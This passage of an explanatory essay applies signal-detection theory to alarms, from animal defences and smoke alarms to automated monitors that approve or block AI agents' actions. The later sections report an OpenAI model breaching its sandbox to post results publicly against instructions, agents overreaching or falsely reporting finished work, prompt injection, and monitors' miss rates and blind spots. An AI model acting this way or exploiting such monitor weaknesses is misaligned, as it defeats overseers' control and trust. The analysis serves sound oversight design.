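Whether or not beliefs are biased, the principle is hard to test if someone can choose the H/D ratio after seeing an animal's behaviour. With a d′ of 2 and a threat base rate of 10%, the ideal false-alarm rate is 16% for an H/D of 10, 58% for an H/D of 100 and 91% for an H/D of 1,000. An animal with any of these rates can therefore be declared well designed by choosing the ratio that fits.

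The other quantities are often just as uncertain. In 2005 Nesse knew of no biological defence whose cue distributions had been measured. Without those measurements, a biologist can adjust d′ as well as the costs.

Error management theory is more flexible still, because it can explain both caution and confidence. Haselton and Nettle expect people to be too fearful of outside threats and too hopeful about their own efforts. They admit that people's tendency to underestimate their health risks seems at first to be the opposite of what the theory predicts, but suggest that people are really overestimating how well they can protect themselves. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Johnson and colleagues go further and suggest that most if not all psychological biases would fit the theory, but if a theory can fit so many kinds of bias, any one of them is weaker evidence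 for it.

### Tests that could fail

The most direct test is to measure the harm done by missed predators and needless flights separately from the animal's behaviour. Suppose that an animal flees from 84% of predators and 16% of harmless animals, and that predators make up a tenth of all the animals it meets. If its cues follow two equally wide bell curves, these rates imply a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1. For that criterion to be the best one, a missed predator must do ten times as much harm as a needless flight. Researchers could estimate both harms from records of feeding, survival and breeding. If the true ratio were 1,000, the animal would be fleeing far too rarely, and if it were 2, far too often. Either result would count against the claim that selection had set this threshold well.

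Such records are hard to collect for predators, so Nesse recommends starting with physiological defences. A researcher can give increasing doses of a gut toxin and record when vomiting begins, or increasing doses of endotoxin, the bacterial molecule lipopolysaccharide, and record how high the fever goes. Nesse thought that drug-screening trials might already have produced useful data.

A dose-response curve shows only where the threshold is. Suppose that an animal loses 500 kcal by vomiting, and that each milligram of a toxin does 100 kcal of harm that vomiting would prevent. An animal that could measure the dose perfectly should vomit at anything above 5 mg. If it vomits only above 20 mg, it suffers up to 2,000 kcal of harm to avoid losing 500, which the principle can't easily explain. If it vomits at 1 mg, this might be because the animal sometimes detects only a small part of a large dose.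 But the researcher would have to check how often that happens, because otherwise they could assume whatever frequency fits the result.

Comparing two toxins would avoid some of these measurements. If one toxin does ten times as much harm per milligram as the other, and the animal's ancestors met both equally often, the more harmful toxin should trigger vomiting at about a tenth of the other's dose.

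The principle also predicts how far a threshold should move when circumstances change. With a d′ of 2, doubling the odds of a threat should lower the best threshold by 0.35 standard deviations, and quadrupling them should lower it by 0.69. These shifts don't depend on the original ratio of H to D, so nobody can choose that ratio afterwards to fit the result. An experimenter could vary the odds, measure d′ from the hits and false alarms, and see whether the threshold moves by the predicted amount.

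Several studies have found shifts in the predicted direction. In the touch experiments, for example, volunteers lowered their criterion when they expected a touch. Small birds usually prefer a steady source of food, but Nesse notes that they switch to a riskier one when the steady source would not give them enough to survive the night.

Haselton and Nettle describe an experiment in which people watched a frightening or a romantic film and then judged the expressions on neutral faces. After the frightening film, the participants, who were mostly white, saw more anger in men's faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. After the romantic film, men saw more sexual arousal in women's faces, but women did not see more in anyone's. A general change of mood would not easily explain such specific effects. But the films changed people's feelings, not the danger they faced, so the experiment can't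 show whether the shifts in judgement were the right size.

A defence should also disappear where it has nothing to prevent. Most animals that fall ill after eating a food later avoid it, often after a single experience. Haselton and Nettle cite a 2003 study that found no such learning in vampire bats, which drink fresh blood from living animals and so hardly ever encounter spoiled food. This prediction could have failed, although it concerns whether a defence exists rather than where its threshold is set.

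Researchers who test for shifts need to decide in advance which model applies. The standard criterion implies that an animal should flee more readily where predators are more common, but the foraging model of Trimmer and colleagues sometimes implies the opposite. If researchers can choose between these models after seeing what the animal does, a shift in either direction will seem to confirm the principle. They can settle the choice beforehand by measuring how much each flight reduces the animal's reserves and how often the animal has to flee.

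## What repeated false alarms do to those who must answer them

The impala that hears a possible lion is also the one that runs, and each false alarm uses the same 300 kcal. Many alarms instead alert someone else, who must decide whether to act. If false alarms make that person slower or less willing to respond, each one also weakens the protection against the next real threat. The small, fixed D in Nesse's rule does not include this harm.

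### When a lower threshold protects less

Suppose a shepherd boy rings a bell when he thinks wolves are near, and wolves come on 1 night in 100. A false alarm does the villagers 1 unit of harm, and an attack that nobody stops does 1,000. The boy's hearing gives him a d′ of 2. If the villagers always came, his best threshold would be −0.16, the same as we found for an impala facing a threat with a 1% base rate.

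Now suppose that each false alarm in the past 100 nights makes the villagers one percentage point less likely to come. They may habituate to the bell, as animals do to harmless cues, or conclude that it usually rings for nothing. The share of attacks they stop is the hit rate multiplied by the chance that they come.

| Threshold | False alarms per 100 nights | Attacks detected | Chance that villagers come | Attacks stopped |
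|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 50% | 97.7% | 49% |
| 1 | 15.7 | 84% | 84.3% | 71% |
| 0 | 49.5 | 98% | 50.5% | 49% |
| −0.16 | 55.6 | 98% | 44.4% | 44% |
| −1 | 83.3 | 99.9% | 16.7% | 17% |

If the boy lowers his threshold from 1 to 0, he detects more attacks, but the villagers stop far fewer. They stop only 44% of attacks at the threshold that would be best if they always came.

The rule goes wrong because its D is too small. At a threshold of 1, a false alarm lowers the villagers' response by one percentage point over the next 100 nights. On average, one attack will come in that time, and the boy has an 84% chance of detecting it. The weaker response therefore adds about 8.4 units of expected harm to the original 1, so D should be about 9.4.

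The result depends on how quickly people lose trust. If each false alarm lowered the response by only a tenth of a percentage point, the threshold of −0.16 would stop 93% of attacks and a threshold of 1 would stop 83%. We therefore need to know how much people discount alarms in practice.

### Smoke alarms that people switch off

Some people respond to repeated false alarms by disabling the alarm. Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms* reports National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) figures for American home fires between 2012 and 2016. In fires that killed someone, 40% of homes had no smoke alarm, and in another 17% the alarm failed to operate. Among malfunctioning alarms, 43% had missing or disconnected batteries. A 2015 NFPA fact sheet puts this share at 46% and lists the leading reason for disconnection as nuisance alarms,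 which are false alarms from sources such as cooking.

Mains-powered alarms are harder to disable. According to NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, they operated in 94% of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery-powered alarms. But people disabling alarms out of annoyance explains only part of this difference, because batteries also run flat.

A survey of ordinary homes suggests deliberate disabling is less common than the fire figures imply. For the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), interviewers visited 1,060 households and tested alarms in most of them. About 99% of households had a smoke alarm, but 16% had no working alarm of any kind. Only 8% of those with smoke alarms thought some of theirs weren't working, and about a quarter of this group, or roughly 2% of households,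 admitted disabling them. Of the 12 households that had disconnected an alarm, four said it was a nuisance and five said it no longer worked.

The two sets of figures measure different things. The survey relies on people knowing and admitting what they did, while the NFPA counts alarms that failed during fires. Homes where people often burn food may have both more false alarms and more fires, so people would disable alarms most often in the homes where doing so is most dangerous.

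False alarms do have one benefit, since they can show that a smoke alarm works. A third of households with smoke alarms never test them, and about a quarter of these told the interviewers they didn't need to because the alarms go off occasionally anyway.

### A standard with limits in both directions

American smoke alarms must meet a manufacturing standard called UL 217. Since June 2024, new alarms have had to detect both smouldering and flaming polyurethane foam, which fills many modern sofas and burns faster than the cotton or horsehair in older ones. They must also pass a cooking test, in which testers broil two frozen hamburgers ten feet away. The alarm must stay silent until the smoke dims a beam of light by more than 1.5% per foot.

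The fire tests require alarms to detect enough fires, and the hamburger test limits false alarms. *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the panel behind the standard added the hamburger test because it worried that the fire tests alone would make alarms too sensitive. When NIST tested 45 older alarms in 2016, none met the new standard.

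*New Tests for Smoke Alarms and Detectors* (2018), from NEMA, an American association of electrical manufacturers, reports that the 2013 fire code required alarms near cookers to resist being set off by normal cooking, starting in 2016. The deadline later moved to 2022 so that engineers could develop a test and manufacturers could design alarms to pass it.

In *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) cooked ten kinds of food in a mock kitchen to find out whether the new alarms give fewer false alarms. They ran 120 tests, half of them with the extractor hood on, and recorded which alarms went off. The older alarms were ionisation, photoelectric or a combination of the two. Ionisation alarms are traditionally better at sensing flaming fires, and photoelectric alarms at sensing smouldering ones.

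| Type of alarm | Went off, hood off | Went off, hood on |
|---|---|---|
| New (four models) | 31% | 8% |
| Older ionisation (two models) | 43% | 9% |
| Older photoelectric (two models) | 12% | 8% |
| Older combined (two models) | 21% | 12% |

With the hood off, frying bacon set off the new alarms 83% of the time. Mensch and colleagues conclude that the new alarms were not clearly better than the old ones at avoiding false alarms from cooking. The kitchen was smaller than the room in the official test, and the alarms were closer to the food, so these percentages may be higher than in a typical home.

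NIST nevertheless considers the standard a success, because the new alarms respond better to fire without going off more often during cooking. In the bell-curve model, they have a higher d′. But people disable an alarm that often disturbs them, even if its d′ is high. An owner who replaces an old photoelectric alarm with a new model may get better warning of a flaming fire but also more reason to take out the battery.

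Moving an alarm further from the stove may help more than replacing it. The researchers hung two extra alarms of one older model closer to the cooking. With the hood off, these went off in 83% and 93% of tests, compared with 32% for the same model further away. In the CPSC survey, 53% of the smoke alarms nearest to kitchens were within ten feet of the stove. The standards body ULSE reports that the 2025 fire code forbids putting an alarm that close unless there is nowhere else for it. In that case, a model that has passed the cooking test may go between six and ten feet away.

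### Tornado warnings and hospital monitors

People can't disable a tornado warning as they can a smoke detector, but they can ignore it. In the early 2010s, about three quarters of American tornado warnings were false. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. False alarms and the length of warning affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not expect to save lives simply by issuing more or fewer warnings. We would expect this near the best threshold in the shepherd's table, where weaker response offsets better detection.

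This is the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, because it is based on actual deaths rather than on what people say they would do. But false alarms were not assigned to areas at random, and places where tornadoes are hard to predict may also be dangerous in ways that the analysis did not account for.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they would take protective action such as sheltering. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio bore no relation to the real one. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

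If residents don't know how often their local warnings are false, the ratio probably doesn't change what they do. They may not know this because a warning can count as false when a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, which a resident might remember as a narrow escape. But the survey relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and they may overstate how carefully they respond. The two studies leave the size of the cry-wolf effect for tornadoes uncertain.

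The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that tornado forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years, but that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". As a result, they give fewer false alarms, but miss more tornadoes and leave people less time to take cover.

Hospital staff face far more alarms than people in tornado zones. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. The effect on staff is usually called "alarm fatigue".

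Christopher Bonafide and colleagues looked for this effect in 2015 by filming nurses in a children's hospital. The more unnecessary alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next one. This fits the shepherd example, though nurses with many alarms may also respond slowly because they are busy.

### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

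Even an excellent detector will give mostly false alarms if the threat is rare enough. Suppose a detector catches 99% of threats and goes off on 1% of harmless occasions, and a threat is present on one occasion in 10,000. In a million occasions there are 100 threats, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless occasions. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

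Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a network produces a million records of activity a day, and 20 of them come from intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be.

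In the first example, perfect sensitivity would catch one more threat but leave the share of alarms that are real at about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but if the detector's cues follow two equally wide bell curves, one for threats and one for harmless events, it would then catch only about 82% of threats.

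A second detector works better if its errors are independent of the first one's, as with the two photocells in Forsdyke's scintillation counter. If each detector is as accurate as the original and both must go off to raise an alarm, they catch 98% of threats, and about half of the alarms are real.

### Searching for rare targets

Somebody usually has to check which alarms are real, and people are worse at finding a target when it is rare. This is known as the low-prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005. People in their study missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

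Someone who checks a detector's alarms all day, or approves one request after another from an AI agent, is also searching for rare targets. In the example with 10,098 alarms, about 1% are real. If the person checking them missed 30% of the real ones, as in Wolfe's experiment, that person and a detector with 99% sensitivity would together stop only 69% of threats.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe two likely reasons why people miss rare targets. People who seldom find a target give up each search sooner, and they also demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) usually stays the same. A stricter threshold makes sense when targets are rare and the only aim is to make as few errors as possible, but it is wrong for someone looking for cancer, because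 a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Kunar and colleagues tested whether feedback could reverse the shift. They asked 60 people with no medical training to look for cancer in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. Four times during the task, some participants received false feedback about how many cancers they were missing:

- A third heard that they were missing about 40%, while most people missed 20%.
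- A third heard that they were missing about 16.5%, slightly fewer than most people.
- A third received no feedback.

Participants told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the other two groups, but they also gave more false alarms. Their d′ did not detectably change, so the feedback had mainly lowered their threshold. Praise made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, half of the 40 new participants were told they were making too many errors of both kinds. They gave more false alarms than the control group and did not clearly miss fewer cancers, so the criticism did not make them better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

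Motivating participants gave more promising results. In another experiment, those who first read a passage about the importance of detecting cancer missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms. They also searched longer before deciding that an image was clear, which may explain both results. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find a letter T among Ls, but did not help them find cancers.

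These experiments had only 20 people in each group, and none was a radiologist who would have to live with the consequences of a missed cancer. Cancer was also more common than in real screening. Still, the first result suggests that pressure to miss nothing may simply produce more false alarms. In real screening, a false alarm brings a woman back for unnecessary tests. Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting anxiety can last up to a year, and that women who have had a false alarm are more likely to delay or decline their next screening. Delaying or declining it can reduce the chance of detecting a later cancer.

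Earlier experiments found that two people checking the same image miss fewer rare targets than one person does. Software that marks suspicious areas also helps when it is right, but people rely on it too much and miss more cancers when it is wrong than they would without it.

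## Choosing thresholds for detectors that watch AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or running commands. A person who has to approve these actions one after another will miss many of the rare dangerous ones, so companies have begun to use automatic detectors instead. These look for boundary violations, which are actions involving systems, data or permissions that the agent had no authority to use.

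OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a violation by a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions tell entrants to post their results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one found a weakness after an hour and published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

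Many violations are more ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Anthropic designed its detector mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager agents, which understand the user's goal but go further than the user would allow. The detector should also stop prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

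### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each proposed action a score and stops the action if the score is above a threshold, much as the impala runs from any noise above a certain loudness. Suppose the score is p, the probability that the action is a violation. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

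Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Letting the action go ahead costs p × C_FN on average. If stopping a real violation costs nothing, stopping the action costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies this formula to security staff's choice of which alerts to investigate. It assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%.

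Even a justified stop often takes up someone's time, because they have to read the alarm and decide what to do. If every stop causes a loss of D, the impala's rule applies and the threshold is D/H, which is 10% when H is ten times D. The first formula gives the same answer if C_FP is D and C_FN is H − D, which is how much worse a miss is than a hit. The choice of formula hardly matters for serious violations. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the first formula gives a threshold of 0.0999% and the impala's rule gives 0.1%.

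Both formulas need calibrated scores, meaning that one in ten actions with a score of 10% should turn out to be a violation. Many models give scores that are systematically too high or too low, so Chowdhury and Tanvir correct the scores before applying the threshold. In their simulation, which used a public collection of network attacks, this method reduced the total loss from errors by orders of magnitude compared with investigating only alerts that scored above 70%. This is not surprising, because a 70% cutoff is bound to do badly when misses are so much worse than false alarms. The simulation also did not include real security staff.

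### Higher stakes and longer tasks

The next table applies if one action in 1,000 is a violation and the scores for harmless actions and violations follow equally wide bell curves with a d′ of 4. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the average score for harmless actions.

| H/D | Threshold | Violations missed | False-alarm rate | Chance of a false stop in 200 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
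| 10 | 3.18 | 20.5% | 0.07% | 14% |
| 100 | 2.58 | 7.8% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1.42 | 0.5% | 7.7% | over 99.99% |

As with the impala, a tenfold rise in H lowers the threshold by only about 2.3/d′ standard deviations, or 0.58 here, so even a rough estimate of H is useful. If H is really 1,000 D but the designer sets the threshold for 100 D, the average loss is about 80% higher than with the best threshold, but still 92% lower than with no detector.

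However, moving the threshold does not fully make up for higher stakes. When H rises from 100 D to 1,000 D, the best detector misses 2.3% of violations instead of 7.8%, but each miss does ten times as much harm, so total harm from misses almost triples. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, argues from a theoretical model that a threshold should move with the stakes, but that a detector with any fixed miss rate will eventually be ruinous if the stakes keep rising. The designer then has to improve the detector or limit the harm that a single action can do, for example by capping an agent's spending.

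The last column of the table shows why low false-alarm rates matter so much for agents. At a rate of 0.5%, each harmless action has a 99.5% chance of passing. The chance that 200 harmless actions all pass is 0.995^200, or 37%, so the chance of at least one false stop is 63%. Cutting that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent that needs a harmless but suspicious-looking command may use it many times in one task. Fewer tasks would then be affected, but those affected would have several false stops.

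### Responses short of stopping

Besides stopping an action or ignoring it, a detector can log it for someone to review later, ask the user, pause the whole session or end the task. Each response has its own threshold. In the example below, losses are measured in minutes of someone's time, and a violation does harm worth 1,000 minutes.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Best when the chance of a violation is |
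|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 0% | below 0.05% |
| Log | 0.1 | 20% | 0.05% to 0.38% |
| Ask | 2 | 70% | 0.38% to 9% |
| Pause | 20 | 90% | 9% to 40% |
| Stop | 60 | 100% | above 40% |

Each threshold is the extra time lost to the stronger response divided by the extra harm it would prevent. Pausing takes 18 minutes more than asking and prevents another 200 minutes of harm, so it becomes worthwhile when the chance of a violation reaches 18/200, or 9%. This applies the rule for partial defences one step at a time. If the detector could only stop the task or allow the action, its threshold would be 6%, so it would allow an action with a 5% chance of being a violation.

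Asking may prevent far less than the assumed 70% of harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent, and a research company replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If asking prevented just 13.6% of the harm in the table, it would be worse than logging at any probability, because it would cost more and prevent less.

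The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts, which suggests that they do use their judgement when the question is less routine.

Companies combine several responses. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and needs permission to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, an automatic reviewer can approve low-risk requests, as well as high-risk ones that the user has clearly authorised. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals,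 the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Anthropic's detector also gives the agent a reason for each refusal so the agent can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the detector hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. Anthropic points out that a false alarm then usually leads to only one retry. This makes D smaller, so the detector can use a lower threshold.

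### A quick screen and a slower check

Anthropic's auto mode, which approves or refuses actions for its coding agent Claude Code, has two stages of checks. It lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without a check. For most other actions, a language model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the same model considers the action again and reasons step by step before it decides. This second check takes more computation, but it is needed only for the small share of actions that fail the first.

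Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the violations. With both stages, the detector blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the violations.

If one action in 1,000 is a violation, then in a million actions the second stage prevents about 81,000 false stops but lets through about 104 more violations. It is worthwhile as long as a violation does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false stop. If a mistake could destroy a company's main database, the quick filter alone might be better, despite its false alarms. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

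The second stage raises the threshold, and its slower reasoning also helps to tell violations from harmless actions. If the scores for each group follow equally wide bell curves, the quick filter's error rates imply a d′ of about 2.9. Raising its threshold until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would make it miss about 41% of violations. Both stages together miss 17% at that same rate, which implies a d′ of about 3.6.

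But both stages use the same model and read the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In the immune system, a second signal helps because it brings new information. The equivalent for an agent would be a second check that looks at different evidence.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that tests a command before a model decides whether to allow it. The paper gives the example of a command that deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on another file in the project, so the same command may be harmless in one project and destroy the source code in another. A detector that reads only the command can't distinguish these cases. Caper runs the command in a copy of the project, records what it changes, reads or tries to send, and gives this record to the model. If the model refuses the command, Caper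 restores the earlier state.

To test Caper, Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which a tool that the agent had to run would secretly delete or overwrite a file, and 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Giving the deciding model a prediction of the command's effects, instead of a record of them, reduced harm but not false alarms. Giving it the record reduced both, which changing the threshold could not have done.

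Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around harm that a command's text doesn't reveal, so Caper's large advantage is unsurprising. On a more varied set of 682 tasks that they didn't design, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run.

An agent's comments on its own actions are less useful evidence. Anthropic removes these comments from the text its detector reads, so that the agent can't talk the detector into approving something. The detector did worse when Anthropic left in both the comments and the results of earlier actions. An agent can also be wrong about its own work without trying to persuade anyone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents and found that in 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that it had completed the task although its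 work failed more than half of the hidden tests.

### How well current detectors do

Published error rates vary widely, even for the same detector. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode with requests that were deliberately unclear about what the agent could touch. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in this test, auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions that overstepped the request and 22 of the 111 that did not. The table compares these results with the companies' own figures.

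| Detector | Tested on | False-alarm rate | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, quick filter (Anthropic) | Real actions | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic) | Real actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic) | Artificial attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| Auto mode (Anthropic, August 2026) | Dangerous commands from the tester study | – | 11% |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | Ambiguous requests | 19.8% | 81.0% |
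| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Real requests for false alarms, artificial overeager actions for misses | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Artificial prompt injections | – | 0.7% |

In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode blocked about a fifth of the violations and about a fifth of the harmless actions. It was therefore no better than chance at telling them apart, and a different threshold would not have helped. But the test deliberately used hard cases. Another Claude model, with some human checking, decided which actions counted as violations, and people might reasonably disagree about what an ambiguous request allows.

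Many of the misses also involved kinds of action that the detector doesn't check. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that these kinds made up 36.8% of the actions, and BestHub's figures imply that they included 51 of the 115 misses. To catch them, Anthropic would have to check more kinds of action, which would probably cause more false alarms.

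Anthropic also links its detector's 17% miss rate to ambiguous requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the detector identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The false-alarm rate for Codex is somewhat uncertain. Trębacz and colleagues based it on how often the reviewer refused requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

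A stricter setting can also add false alarms for reasons unrelated to the threshold. *Parallax* (2026) tested one guard at two settings. The default setting blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, and the maximum-security setting blocked 18. Of those 18 false alarms, 14 came from a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text, which the stricter setting also applied to actions such as writing files and sending emails. The default setting could still block a few percent of legitimate actions in longer use, because a guard with a 5% false-alarm rate would block none of 50 about 8% of the time.

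### Where the comparison with bodies breaks down

In 1994, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed detecting computer viruses with a method modelled on how the thymus screens T cells. The method generates detectors at random, discards any that match the computer's normal data, and uses the rest to watch for changes. The analogy is imperfect because most of a body's own molecules stay the same for life, whereas a healthy computer changes every time someone installs a program. An agent's harmless actions vary even more, because each task is different.

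#### Too few disasters to learn from

Natural selection could adjust the impala's threshold because lions killed so many impalas. We have no comparable record of disasters caused by AI agents. Qian points out that a well-run system makes examples of disasters even scarcer, because it passes dangerous cases to someone else before they turn into disasters. So training examples have to come from past incidents, simulations or the failures of other systems.

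The shortage also makes error rates hard to measure. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of violations, a developer would need to test it on about 300 real violations, and it would have to catch every one.

Developers can partly make up for this by learning from violations that did little harm. After incidents like the GitHub post, OpenAI suspended access to its long-running model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor. When it recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more violations, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. Developers can also pay others to attack the detector. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic, which then gave auto mode more information about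 the project it was protecting. The share of Apollo's attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

#### Tests that are unlike real use

An animal's threshold can adapt to how common predators are where it lives, but designers often have to set a detector's threshold using tests in which violations are far more common than in real use. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 56% of the actions were violations.

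This matters even if the detector is equally good in both settings. Suppose a designer calibrates a detector on a test in which half of the actions are violations, then uses it where only one in 1,000 is. An action that scores 50% on the test's scale has only a 0.1% chance of being a violation in use. If H is 100 times D, the detector should stop any action whose actual chance of being a violation is above 1%, which means a test score above 91%. If the designer leaves the scores unadjusted and stops every action scoring above 1%, then with a d′ of 4 the false-alarm rate will be about 20% instead of 0.5%.

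That mistake is easy to correct once the designer has a rough idea of the real base rate. It is harder to correct when the real violations differ in kind from the test ones. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review stopped 99.3% of their artificial prompt injections. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to compare its products with OpenAI's, tried 72 attacks ten times each on an OpenAI model. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with no reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped only about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a detector's score on its developer's own attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against someone else's.

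False alarms are easier to study because harmless actions are plentiful. A developer can run a new detector on real sessions without letting it block anything, and count the actions it would have stopped.

#### Copies with the same blind spot

Copies of a detector all have the same weaknesses, whereas impalas differ in their hearing and their thresholds, so a lion that one impala fails to notice may still alarm another. Suppose 1,000 agents attempt the same kind of violation, each watched by a copy of a detector that misses 5% of violations on average. If the copies made independent errors, about 50 of the attempts would succeed. If they all share one blind spot, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that none will succeed and a 5% chance that all 1,000 will.

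A designer who fears that outcome may want to limit the worst losses rather than the average. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, show how to choose a threshold this way. They do so because using one fixed rule in many places concentrates the risk of extreme losses, which they measure by the average loss in the worst cases. In their example of software that reads mammograms, a threshold chosen to minimise errors carried up to four times as much of this risk as the best threshold. Minimising errors treats false alarms and missed cancers alike, so the comparison doesn't show how much their method would improve on the D/H rule, which already allows for the greater harm of a missed cancer.

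Changing the threshold can't remove a blind spot, however. Qian proves that if a detector receives the same information about a safe case and a dangerous one, it must let both through equally often. This happens when a detector reads only the text of Wu and colleagues' rebuild command. Adding a detector that uses different evidence, such as the command's actual effects, remedies this. Simple fixed rules can also help. For example, auto mode is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party, whatever the user seems to have agreed to.

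#### Agents that work around the detector

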